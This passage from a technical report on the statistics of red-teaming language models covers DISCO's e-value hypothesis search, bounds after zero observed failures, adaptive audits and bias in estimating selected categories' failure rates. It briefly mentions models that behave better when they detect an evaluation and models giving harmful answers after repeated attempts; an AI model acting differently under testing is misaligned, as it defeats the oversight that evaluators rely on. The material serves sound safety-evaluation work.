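1. A language model picks an existing hypothesis or invents a new one.
2. The program sends a batch of new queries to the target model and computes a p-value.
3. It converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies that hypothesis's account by it.
4. When the budget runs out, it applies e-BH, with K equal to the number of hypotheses it actually tested.

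The conversion in step 3 is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the team fixes beforehand. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and two such rounds give 25. Smaller values of κ make more aggressive bets.

To make step 4 valid, DISCO limits how the evidence can influence the search. Its freezing rule ends the testing of a hypothesis when its balance reaches a set maximum (50 in the experiments) or after a set number of rounds (three in the experiments). Its binning rule hides the exact balance from the language model that chooses hypotheses. That model receives only the range the balance falls in, such as below 0.99, between 0.99 and 50, or above 50, and it never receives the target's outputs.

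These rules repair the proof. Once the sequence of ranges is known, the exact balance of a false hypothesis has no further connection with how many other hypotheses the program tests. K can then be treated as fixed, and a simulation can supply the average balance of a false hypothesis that stays below the maximum. The resulting guarantee is

false discovery rate ≤ α × E + K_max × P

E is the largest such average over the permitted numbers of rounds, P is the probability that a false hypothesis reaches the maximum balance, and K_max is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. With K_max at 30, a target of 5%, κ at 0.5 and a maximum balance of 200, E is 1.00 and P is 0.006%, so the bound is 5.2%. Lowering κ to 0.2 and the maximum balance to 50 reduces E to 0.75 but raises P to 0.26%, which brings the bound to almost 12%. The program can compensate by running e-BH at a stricter level.

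Besides freezing and binning, the guarantee assumes that the p-values have a known distribution under the null hypothesis. Randomising them slightly can ensure this. The guarantee also assumes that each response depends only on its own query, which would be false if a developer updated the model halfway through a campaign.

The experiments used a second version of the guarantee, calculated after each run from the rounds that took place. With high probability, no false hypothesis reaches the maximum balance, and in those runs the expected share of false discoveries is at most the target. That probability was at least 95.9% on average for the text tasks and 97.7% for the image tasks. With a target of 10%, the bound over all runs is therefore about 12% to 14%.

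### Measured false discovery rates

Madras and colleagues first tested DISCO on artificial data, where they knew which patterns were real. Its false discovery rate stayed below all four targets, from 1% to 20%, and it found more of the real patterns than an adaptive version of e-BH that reserved places in advance. They then ran five tasks in which language models did the searching:

| Task | Question about the target model | Query budget | Queries per round |
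|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | For which dishes are recipes longer in one language, English or French? | 900 | 30 |
| Hedging | On which topics do answers contain no hedging words? | 600 | 20 |
| Cats | Which prompts produce cats of a particular colour? | 400 | 20 |
| Handedness | Which activities produce mostly right-handed people? | 400 | 20 |
| Symmetry | Which patterns can the model mirror accurately? | 400 | 50 |

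Nobody has a complete list of a real model's behaviours, so the researchers measured false discoveries by replication. They tested each discovered behaviour again on 100 new queries. Under a true null hypothesis, the new p-value exceeds 0.5 half the time, so the Storey estimator doubles the share of p-values above 0.5 to estimate the share of false discoveries. If two of ten discoveries have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is 40%. As a simpler check, the researchers counted a discovery as true if its new p-value was 0.05 or lower.

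They compared DISCO with five heuristic methods that use a language model's judgement or raw rates instead of a statistical test. These included asking the target to describe its own behaviour, adaptive red-teaming with unusual queries, and an "investigator agent" that keeps a log of its findings. Averaged over all tasks, the heuristics had false discovery rates of about 0.4 or more, and the worst was close to 0.95 in some settings. In one case, an image model predicted that it would do poorly at mirroring dense or fragmented patterns, but it succeeded on 99 of 100 new ones.

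The averages conceal large differences. On text tasks, the investigator agent's rate was 27%, and adaptive red-teaming had a rate of only 8% in the word-count task when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the searching. The next table gives the average number of discoveries that passed the simpler check and the Storey estimate of the false discovery rate:

| Method | True discoveries, text | False discovery rate, text | True discoveries, images | False discovery rate, images |
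|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 1.0 | 93% | 3.6 | 67% |
| Self-report with e-BH | 0.5 | 1% | 2.4 | 19% |
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Adaptive e-BH with reserved places | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |

Adding e-BH to the heuristic methods brought their false discovery rates down to around the 10% target on average, although self-report's rate was still 29% on the handedness task. It also reduced their true discoveries by 36%. The stricter evidence requirement explains only part of that loss, because the e-BH versions also used half of their budget for testing instead of searching.

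DISCO found considerably more than the version with reserved places, except on the symmetry task, where both methods averaged about one true discovery. In the word-count task, a budget of 900 queries in batches of 30 allows for 30 hypotheses, so a lone discovery with reserved places needs an e-value of 300 at a 10% target. If DISCO tests only 12 hypotheses, a lone discovery needs an e-value of about 120, before DISCO's own adjustments. DISCO's rules also make boosting possible.

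Hiding the outputs from the searching model did little harm. A variant of DISCO that could read them averaged 5.3 true discoveries on text tasks, compared with 8.9 for the version with three ranges, and the two were nearly equal on images. The variant's guarantee also becomes much weaker if a hypothesis ends with a balance just below the maximum.

A cruder method, which claimed any hypothesis whose account reached 10, performed about as well as DISCO on the five tasks, with a false discovery rate of around 1%. But on the artificial data, where real patterns were rare, its false discovery rate exceeded the targets. Almost any rule produces few false claims when most of the hypotheses a search proposes are true. A red team that expects most of its categories to be below the threshold is closer to the artificial case.

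### Using DISCO in a red-team campaign

All five tasks concern benign behaviour, such as the colour of cats, and none involves harmful requests. The replication also used the same models and method of generating queries as the search, so a flaw in either could make a false pattern replicate. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a discovery may not hold for prompts written differently.

The batches would also have to be larger. Three rounds of 30 prompts give a hypothesis at most 90 prompts. If a category's true failure rate is 5% and the threshold is 2%, even a bet designed for those rates would typically grow to only about 4 times its starting value after 90 prompts. With three rounds of 150, it would typically grow to more than 1,000 times its starting value.

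A campaign with 12 fixed categories doesn't need DISCO, because the number of categories, K, is known and ordinary e-BH lets testers read every response. DISCO is useful when a program generates the categories and nobody can predict how many it will try. People who invent categories by reading failures would break the binning rule, so they should either reserve low-weight places for new categories or fix a final list and test it on new prompts.

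## What it means when no category stands out

The tests described so far look for categories whose failure rate exceeds 2%. Often they find none, and enrichment drops most categories before a final test. In the shared campaign, the team drops eight of its 12 categories after 50 prompts each, usually with one failure or none. Fifty prompts are too few to justify listing those eight as safe.

### What zero failures in 50 prompts can rule out

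If a category's failure rate is p and its prompts are independent, the probability of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a category with no failures in 50 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, nearly three times the threshold. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of prompts, gives 6%. The 7% quoted earlier for category C came from a two-sided interval. For a category with one failure in 50, the bound is 9.1%.

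*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) states the principle as "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count". Its evaluation method made no false detections among 20 components in a control run. The paper reports this as a false-detection rate of at most 13.9%, below the 20% limit set beforehand, and applies the claim only to components sampled in the same way.

To get the bound below 2%, a category needs 149 prompts without a failure. Doing this for all 12 categories takes 1,788 prompts, which fits within the shared campaign's budget. The team could then claim that every category is below 2% without correcting for multiple tests, because the claim is false only if some category is at 2% or more, and such a category has less than a 5% chance of producing 149 clean responses. But few models would pass. Even if every category had a true failure rate of 0.1%, all 1,788 responses would be clean only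 17% of the time. Allowing one failure per category would take 236 prompts in each, or 2,832 in all, which is more than the whole budget.

The bound is also less reliable for categories that the team dropped because they looked good. Suppose one category has a true failure rate of 6% and the other eleven each have a rate of 2%. Across all campaigns, the 6% category has no failures in stage one only 4.5% of the time, so the 5.8% bound is rarely too low. But among the campaigns that drop this category, it has no failures about 25% of the time, and the bound is too low each time.

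### When selection becomes a lottery

When failure rates are low, stage one gives the team almost no basis for selecting categories. A category with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 0.999^50, or about 0.95, probability of producing no failures in a set of 50. At a rate of 0.5%, the probability is 0.995^50, or about 0.78. The second category fails five times as often, but both will usually have zero failures in stage one.

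Suppose one category has a failure rate of 0.5% and the other eleven have a rate of 0.1%. About 45% of the time, the 600 stage-one prompts produce no failures, and the team has to pick all four finalists at random. Across all campaigns, the worst category reaches stage two about 45% of the time, compared with 33% if the team had skipped stage one and picked four categories at random.

If the threshold were 0.1%, a finalist would need three failures in 450 prompts to pass the test, and the category with a 0.5% failure rate would reach that number 39% of the time. The enriched plan would select and confirm this category about 18% of the time, against 8% for an even split, so enrichment helps but still usually misses it. A 95% chance of seeing even one failure from the category in stage one would take 598 prompts per category, which adds up to about three times the campaign's whole budget. Similarly,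 adaptive allocation saved nothing on JailbreakBench because the model refused nearly every request.

Real failure rates can be much lower than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a group of misbehaviours that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, a set of 50 prompts would produce any failures at most 0.5% of the time. A team that expects such rates would do better to choose its finalist categories by severity of harm, or by the record of earlier models, than by a single stray failure.

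### How far a clean result should move the odds

An upper bound gives the rates that a clean result leaves open, but not how much the result should change anyone's mind. Kaur, in a paper from July 2026, measures this by comparing two hypotheses, a high failure rate and a low one. After n clean responses, the likelihood ratio is

likelihood ratio = ((1 − high rate) ÷ (1 − low rate))^n

The new odds of the high rate are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence for either rate, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the low rate.

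Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark. If the two possible failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so someone who thought the rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance falls to 7%. For a dropped category in the shared campaign, 50 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.60 between rates of 2% and 1%, which lowers the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 38%. With 450 clean prompts, the ratio is 0.01.

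A team can turn the formula around to find how many clean prompts it needs for a target ratio τ:

n ≥ ln(τ) ÷ ln((1 − high rate) ÷ (1 − low rate)) ≈ −ln(τ) ÷ (high rate − low rate)

The table shows Kaur's results when the low rate is half the high one. The last row shows a simpler standard that uses only the high rate.

| What the clean result should do | High rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
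| Halve the odds of the high rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the high rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The right target depends on the stakes. If deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds are even, Kaur's rule sets τ at 0.01, the value in the third row.

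Kaur defines a budget's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result within that budget can move the odds. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, no clean result can halve the odds once the high rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that if a kind of harm is that rare, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence, but doesn't claim that any particular kind is.

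The paper also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result provides about 1.4 times as much evidence (on a logarithmic scale) as one failure. We would expect about five failures at the high rate and two or three at the low rate, so a single failure also favours the low rate. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the high rate, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54, and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

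### Searches that can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one

The same formula applies to a whole red-team campaign if we replace the two failure rates with the probabilities that the campaign reports a problem in an unsafe model (q₁) and in an acceptable one (q₀). A campaign can report a problem in an acceptable model if, for instance, the judge raises a false alarm. The likelihood ratio after n campaigns that report no problem is ((1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀))^n.

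If q₁ and q₀ are both 90%, the ratio is 1. An empty campaign then provides no evidence, even though the campaign nearly always succeeds, because it was equally likely to fail against either model. If q₀ is 10% instead, a single empty campaign divides the odds by nine. If q₀ is 85%, five empty campaigns divide them by less than eight. This is why Kaur thinks attack success rates are the wrong way to judge a red-teaming method.

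To estimate q₁, a team needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the weakness. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure detects the weakness in them. Even a measured q₁ may be too high if the model under test behaves better when it detects an evaluation.

The planning calculations can supply q₁ for the shared campaign, at least for an ideal judge and independent prompts. The plan has a 67% chance of detecting a category with a 5% failure rate when the other eleven are at 2%. If no finalist passes its test, the likelihood ratio of having one such weak category to having all 12 categories at 2% is about 0.33. The ratio is about 0.6 for a weak category at 4% and about 0.08 for one at 8%, so a campaign in which no finalist passes is good evidence against a severe weak spot but poor evidence against a moderate one.

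### Independent trials and adaptive search

All these figures assume independent trials. If the 50 prompts came from ten templates that each work every time or never, the upper bound after zero failures would be 26% instead of 5.8%.

The problem is more extreme with an adaptive tester. If an expert sends a hundred messages and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts one trial. Further trials require starting again with a different tester or random seed and no shared information. Counting the messages separately would make a search that found no failures look up to a hundred times more informative than it was. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that software-testing programs also break the independence assumption behind the usual risk estimates when they use earlier results to choose new tests. It suggests borrowing corrections from ecology, where researchers who search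 near earlier finds weight each observation according to its chance of being included.

Kaur considers the effect of adaptive search on rare failures the most important open question about these limits. With plain sampling, the required number of prompts grows in proportion to 1/p, so an adaptive method that needed fewer would change these limits. Kaur suspects the effect may be the opposite if a model infers that it is being tested and adopts one policy for the whole evaluation, because every response would then depend on that policy and further prompts would reveal little more.

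Two recent methods do beat plain counting for a narrower task, estimating how often a model fails on a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and then correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = average of (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the altered model) × (1 for a failure, otherwise 0)

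This work estimated failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples, where plain sampling would usually find no failures. It also showed that a single clean response establishes little. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when each was tried once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes the second method, which is closer to enrichment. It periodically moves the sampling budget toward partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure, and weights each response to keep the estimate unbiased. On a task with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best versions were about twice as efficient as plain sampling. When the researchers grouped the partial responses at random, efficiency fell to less than a fifth of plain sampling's,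 and 91% of the runs estimated the rate as zero. An unbiased method can therefore still return zero in nearly every run if the signal that guides its search is useless.

Both methods need access to the model's internals, which outside red teams seldom have, and neither estimates a category's failure rate. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. Forecasting methods try to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to a much larger number of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) acknowledges that this works only if future queries resemble past ones, and proposes checking whether the test set reaches the extreme tail.

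### Two null hypotheses for an adaptive audit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't imply that the risks are low, and notes that the make-up of the red team, its instructions and its tools can all change the outcome. A paper from May 2026 builds the skill of the search into the claim itself. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which average performance falls below a threshold. They then test two null hypotheses:

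- The model's null holds that no such subgroup exists. Rejecting it means that the model has a failure mode somewhere, though the test doesn't have to identify the worst one.
- The auditor's null holds that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor's strategy will settle on failing subgroups and stay with them. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

Each test is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid however the auditor chooses cases. The test of the model's null can start with the first case, but the test of the auditor's null has to wait until the budget runs out. Suppose the budget is 40 cases, and two audits have identical results after 30. The first auditor would find a failing subgroup at case 35, while the second never would. A test at case 30 uses the same data in both audits, so it must reject with the same probability in both. If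 it wrongly rejects the first auditor's null at most 5% of the time, it can correctly reject the second's at most 5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues prove that this holds for any valid test, so good results in the first few dozen cases don't justify declaring an early pass.

The two hypotheses can both be false. This happens when the model has a failure mode that the auditor never finds, and the model can then pass a weak audit without any statistical mistake. In simulations where the researchers gave a model poor accuracy on chemistry questions, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed it in this way.

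Passing supports a claim about the whole model only if the auditor's strategy is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that its choices eventually settle on failing subgroups whenever a failure mode exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the two hypotheses become opposites as the budget grows. Many strategies meet the condition, including random sampling combined with a model that learns where the failures are. But the condition concerns an unlimited budget, and nothing guarantees that a particular strategy will settle on failing subgroups within 40 cases or 2,400.

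A red-teaming campaign that reserves some prompts for every category never settles on the failing categories. It therefore has to keep the reserved prompts out of the auditor's test, or a model with a known weak spot could pass. If the red team writes its prompts instead of drawing them from real use, a pass applies only to the kinds of prompt it wrote. Zhou and colleagues make this point about generated test cases.

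### The clinical-notes audit

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from hospital notes. The system fills in 28 categories, such as housing needs and substance use. Human experts had annotated 81 notes for every category, giving 2,268 answers to check against. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but accuracy ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use. At a threshold of 83%, 11 of the 28 categories were failing.

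The auditor began with 20 random cases. After each new annotation, it retrained a small neural network to predict accuracy from the text. If the network predicted accuracy below the threshold for a large enough group of cases, the auditor sampled from that group. Otherwise, it explored cases whose accuracy could plausibly be low. Over 40 repetitions, the auditor concentrated its sampling heavily on the weak categories, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. The auditor had no list of categories, but the text it used included each category's definition, which must have made the categories much easier to separate.

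The most effective version of the test adjusted the size of its bets as results came in and spread its stake over many possible starting points, so that a slow start while the auditor was still learning didn't use up the stake. In the chemistry simulations, an auditor that knew the failure mode in advance could expose it with as few as 15 to 25 cases.

Those small numbers depend on high failure rates. Answers in the worst clinical category were wrong 42% of the time, against a permitted 17%. With a 2% threshold and a category that fails 5% of the time, a tester who already knew which category to test would typically need around 200 prompts to reach an e-value of 20. Passing an audit would also be slow. If the team bets that the failure rate is 0.5%, each clean response multiplies the account by 0.995 ÷ 0.98, so reaching 20 takes 198 clean responses in a row after the budget has run out.

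### What a team can say about each category

The wording for a category without a significant result should depend on how much testing it received. These examples use the shared campaign's sample sizes:

| Category | Failures | 95% upper bound | Wording the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | None recorded | None | "We did not test this category." |
| Dropped | 0 in 50 | 5.8% | "We found no failures in 50 prompts, too few to tell whether the rate is below 2%." |
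| Dropped | 1 in 50 | 9.1% | "We found one failure in 50 prompts and did not test further." |
| Fully tested | 0 in 450 | 0.7% | "The failure rate is below 1% for this prompt source, judge and model configuration." |
| Fully tested | 3 in 450 | 1.7% | "The failure rate is below 2%", with the same conditions |
| Fully tested | 9 in 450 | 3.5% | "We could not tell whether the failure rate is above or below 2%." |

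A bound on the failure rate in tested categories doesn't apply to an untested one. A clean result on fraud isn't evidence about weapons, and an average over the tested categories doesn't cover one that nobody thought to include.

For a dropped category, the team should publish the count and the bound but not call the category safe. Testing 149 fresh prompts without a failure would support a firmer statement, and because the prompts are fresh, the reason for dropping the category would no longer matter.

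Full testing often leaves the question open too. The team can call a finalist a weak spot only if it has at least 17 failures in 450, and can say its failure rate is below 2% only if it has at most three. (If the team wants 95% confidence in all such statements about the four finalists together, the limit is two.) Anything from four to 16 supports neither claim. A category with a true failure rate of 1%, half the threshold, gets three failures or fewer only 34% of the time, while one at 0.5% does so 81% of the time. Many acceptable categories will therefore remain unresolved, and a team that reports them as having passed is claiming something its tests didn't show.

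## Estimating and reporting the failure rate of a selected category

Category A passed its test in the shared campaign, so the team can say its failure rate is above 2%. A developer deciding how urgently to fix it will also want to know how far above. The team has three possible estimates: 8.0% from stage one (4 failures in 50), 4.4% from both stages pooled (22 in 500) and 4.0% from stage two (18 in 450).

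### Three estimates for category A

The winner's curse inflates the stage-one figure, affects the pooled figure slightly and leaves the stage-two figure alone. To see how much this matters, suppose that category A's true failure rate is 4% and that the other 11 categories had 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 failures in stage one, as before. Over many repetitions in which category A reaches stage two, the three estimates would behave like this (errors are in percentage points):

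| Estimate | Value for category A | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical total error | Ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 8.0% | +1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2% to 19.2% |
| Pooled | 4.4% | +0.15 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 2.8% to 6.6% |
| Stage two | 4.0% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.4% to 6.2% |

Root-mean-square error measures the typical total error from bias and random variation combined. By this measure, the pooled estimate is slightly better than the stage-two estimate, because its extra 50 prompts reduce random variation enough to outweigh the small bias they add. But the size of that bias depends on the selection rule and the true rate, and a reader can't check either from the counts alone. The stage-two estimate is the better headline figure because it can be reported without explaining this bias.

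The interval for stage two is exact, meaning it is calculated from the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation. Its lower end, 2.4%, is the failure rate at which 18 or more failures in 450 prompts would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end, 6.2%, is the rate at which 18 or fewer would. If the team wants all four finalists' intervals to contain their true failure rates at least 95% of the time, each interval needs a confidence level of 98.75%. Category A's interval then runs from 2.05% to 6.9%, which still just excludes the threshold.

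The team should publish the results for all four finalists, because reporting only the one with the highest count brings back the winner's curse. Suppose the other finalists, B, C and D, had 15, 12 and 9 failures in 450. A reader who sees all four rates, 4.0%, 3.3%, 2.7% and 2.0%, can tell that category A's lead is modest.

### Removing the bias without discarding stage one

An estimate can use the stage-one data and still be unbiased. The method averages the stage-two rate, which is unbiased, over all the ways the 22 failures could have been divided between the stages with category A still selected.

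If 22 failures were scattered at random among the 500 prompts, an average of 2.2 would fall in the first 50. But category A wouldn't have reached stage two with no failures in those 50, and would have had only a one-in-five chance with one. Allowing for this raises the stage-one average to 2.81. That leaves 19.19 failures among the 450 stage-two prompts, for an estimated failure rate of 4.3%. The estimate's standard deviation is about 0.89 points, slightly lower than the 0.92 points from using stage two alone.

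The correction is larger when selection is stricter. If the team had sent only the worst category to stage two, category A would have needed at least three failures to have a chance of being selected, and the same calculation would give 4.0%.

Li, Stallard and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased estimation in two-stage adaptive enrichment designs*, a paper from May 2026, derive one formula of this kind for a broad class of selection rules. When a subgroup continues if its stage-one result exceeds a lower limit L, the estimate is

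X − v × √r × φ(a) ÷ (1 − Φ(a)), where a = √r × (L − X) ÷ v

X is the pooled estimate, v is its standard error, and r is the stage-one sample size divided by the stage-two sample size. φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The correction is large when the pooled estimate is close to the limit and almost zero when the estimate is far above it.

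The example is a simplified version of ENRICH, a trial of surgery for bleeding in the brain, with stage-by-stage results invented to match the published totals. It has 200 patients in stage one and 100 in stage two, a limit of 0.025, and a pooled benefit of 0.057 on a disability scale. The formula lowers the estimated benefit by about a quarter, to 0.042.

They then simulated 100,000 trials in each of five situations. The next table shows some of the results, with effects in standard deviations of the outcome:

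| True effects in the two subgroups | Subgroup selected | Bias of pooled estimate | Mean squared error, pooled | Mean squared error, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Both | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 and 0 | First | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 and 0 | Second | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| 0 and 0 | Both | 0.195 | 0.050 | 0.036 |

The corrected estimate's bias never exceeded 0.005. The pooled estimate was most biased when the trial selected a subgroup that the treatment didn't help, but it usually had a smaller mean squared error than the corrected estimate because it varied less. When the trial continued with one subgroup, the corrected estimate was only slightly better than an estimate from stage two alone, which would have had a mean squared error of 0.040 in every row.

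The formula assumes normally distributed outcomes, which is a poor approximation for four failures in 50 prompts. A red team should count the possible arrangements, as above, or report the stage-two results.

### Intervals that allow for selection

Selection can bias a confidence interval as well as a point estimate. Zhu, Titman and Wan (2026) correct for this in *Confidence intervals and point estimates for treatment effects in adaptive enrichment designs*. For each possible value of the true effect, they calculate how often a trial that made the same selection would produce a result at least as large as the observed one. The 95% interval contains the values for which this probability is between 2.5% and 97.5%. The value for which it is 50% is a median-unbiased estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low.

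They tested the method on simulated trials with two subgroups. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true effect in trials that selected only the first subgroup:

| True effect in the selected subgroup | Ordinary interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95.2% | 94.5% |
| 0 | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| −0.2 | 63.0% | 94.3% |

The ordinary interval works well when the treatment helps the selected subgroup and badly when the treatment harms it. For a red team, it is therefore least reliable for a category that reached stage two by luck. The corrected intervals were 14% to 23% wider than the ordinary ones. They were less reliable when a trial kept both subgroups and the effects differed, because the method then assumes a common effect. With true effects of 0.2 and −0.2, a nominal 97.5% one-sided interval contained the average effect only about 90% of the time.

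Zhu and colleagues also reanalysed a colorectal cancer trial as if it had used enrichment and continued only with patients whose tumours lacked a KRAS mutation. The ordinary estimate was a 27% reduction in the hazard of progression or death, with an interval from 8% to 41%. The median-unbiased estimate was 25%, with a corrected interval from 1% to 41%. Correcting for selection changed the estimate very little, but it left much less assurance that the benefit was more than trivial.

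A confidence interval can have the right coverage on average but too little after a particular selection. *Confidence intervals for two-stage adaptive designs with subpopulation selection* (Li, Stallard and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulation of a treatment that helped nobody. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true value in 95% of all trials, but among the 16% of trials that continued with the full population, it did so only 88% of the time. An earlier method that widens every interval by 3% raised this to 89%. The paper's method, which conditions on the selection, reached 95% with intervals 27% wider.

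For category A, the equivalent calculation with counts from both stages gives an interval from 2.6% to 6.5%. This is almost as wide as the stage-two interval, so the extra work gains very little here. A team can use either interval, but it should choose the method before the campaign. *Confidence Intervals for Adaptive Trial Designs II* (2025) notes that the FDA asks for this in adaptive trials, and also asks sponsors to warn readers if an interval may not have its stated coverage.

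### Resampling and shrinkage

Without stage-two data, a team can use a bootstrap correction, which estimates the winner's curse by repeating the search on redrawn data. For the shared campaign, the team would redraw 50 verdicts with replacement from each category's 50, find the category with the most failures, and subtract that category's original number of failures from its redrawn number. The average difference over many repetitions is about 1.6 failures, or 3.2 percentage points. Subtracting it lowers category A's stage-one rate from 8.0% to 4.8%. The method is less reliable when failures are rare, because a category with no failures in its original 50 verdicts will never have one in the redrawn data.

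León and Anderson use a faster version for subgroups discovered during a trial. In simulations where the treatment had no effect in the subgroup of interest, three search methods overstated the hazard ratio by 57% to 63%. After correction, the average errors were between −10% and +7%. The correction improves the estimated hazard ratio but doesn't make the discovery itself any more trustworthy. The three methods falsely declared a harmful subgroup in 66%, 70% and 98% of those simulations.

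Shrinkage uses the other categories as evidence about this one. If most categories fail about 2.5% of the time, an observed 8% in 50 prompts is more likely to be a moderately high rate with some luck than a true 8%. A shrinkage estimate therefore moves each category's rate towards the average:

shrunken rate = (failures + m × average rate) ÷ (prompts + m)

The effect is the same as adding m imaginary prompts that fail at the average rate. The team can estimate m from how much the categories differ:

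m = average rate × (1 − average rate) ÷ (variance of the true rates) − 1

Stage one had 15 failures in 600 prompts, so the average rate is 2.5%. The variance of the 12 observed rates is 0.000664, and chance alone would produce about 0.000488. The difference, 0.000176, is an estimate of the variance of the true rates, and it makes m about 137. The results are:

| Data | Observed rate | Shrunken rate |
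|---|---|---|
| Category A, stage one | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Category A, both stages | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Dropped category, 1 in 50 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Dropped category, 0 in 50 | 0% | 1.8% |

Shrinkage would have closely predicted category A's stage-two rate from the stage-one data, although a match this close is partly luck. Shrinkage also offsets the downward bias in the dropped categories' rates.

Fifteen failures are too few to estimate the variance of the true rates precisely, and this is the method's weak point. If the variance were twice its estimated value, category A's stage-one estimate would be 4.8% instead of 4.0%. The estimate from both stages would rise only from 4.0% to 4.2%, because the 500 real prompts outweigh the imaginary ones. Shrinkage also underestimates the rates of categories that fail unusually often. For a category with a true failure rate of 8%, the shrunken estimate would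 average 6.8% with 500 prompts and 4.0% with 50.

According to Zhu and colleagues, an earlier comparison of methods for enrichment trials found that shrinkage had the smallest mean squared error and the conditionally unbiased estimator had the largest, though the latter removed the most bias. A red team might use shrunken rates to decide what to fix first, because overall accuracy across the categories matters there, and report the stage-two rate for any claim about a particular category.

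### From category rates to an overall rate

With the counts assumed for the other finalists, the shared campaign produced 69 failures in 2,400 prompts, or 2.9%. The extra prompts sent to the finalists make this too high as an estimate of the model's overall rate:

| | Finalists | Dropped categories |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 65 in 2,000 | 4 in 400 |
| Failure rate | 3.25% | 1.0% |
| Share of prompts | 83% | 17% |
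| Share of categories | 33% | 67% |

To remove this distortion, the team multiplies each category's rate by the share it should have in the total and adds the results. With equal shares, the overall rate is (1/3 × 3.25%) + (2/3 × 1.0%) = 1.75%. Li and colleagues define the treatment effect in a combined population the same way, weighting each subgroup by its share of patients.

However, the reweighted figure is probably too low, because the 1.0% estimate for the dropped categories is biased downward. The average from stage one alone, 2.5% (95% interval 1.4% to 4.1%), avoids that bias, so the team should publish it as the overall figure even though it is less precise.

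Weighting the categories equally may also be wrong. Suppose each of the four finalists accounts for 5% of the harmful requests that users send, and each of the eight dropped categories for 10%. The average stage-one rate was 5.5% for the finalists and 1.0% for the dropped categories, so the weighted overall rate is (20% × 5.5%) + (80% × 1.0%) = 1.9%. This rate describes actual use only if the prompts within each category also resemble what users send.

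### A report entry for category A

A reader should be able to tell from the entry what the team tested, how it came to test it and how sure it is. An entry for category A might look like this, with invented details for the prompts and the judge:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The failure rate in category A is above 2% for the prompt population, model configuration and judge below. |
| Estimate | 4.0% (18 failures in 450 fresh prompts), with an exact 95% interval from 2.4% to 6.2% |
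| Prompt population | Single requests, one per template, drawn at random from a pool written before stage one |
| Model | Named version with the standard system prompt, one attempt per prompt |
| Search | 12 categories with 50 prompts each. The four with the most failures went to stage two, with ties broken by lot. Category A had 4 failures in 50. |
| Test | One-sided binomial test on stage-two prompts only, p = 0.02 after Bonferroni correction for four finalists |
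| Other finalists | 15, 12 and 9 failures in 450, none significant after correction |
| Judge | Named model, instructions and cutoff. Reviewers confirmed all 18 flagged responses and found no missed breaches in a random 43 of the other 432. |
| Limits | The interval covers sampling error only. The audit leaves room for the judge to have missed breaches in up to 6.7% of unflagged responses. The result doesn't show that category A is worse than the other finalists. |
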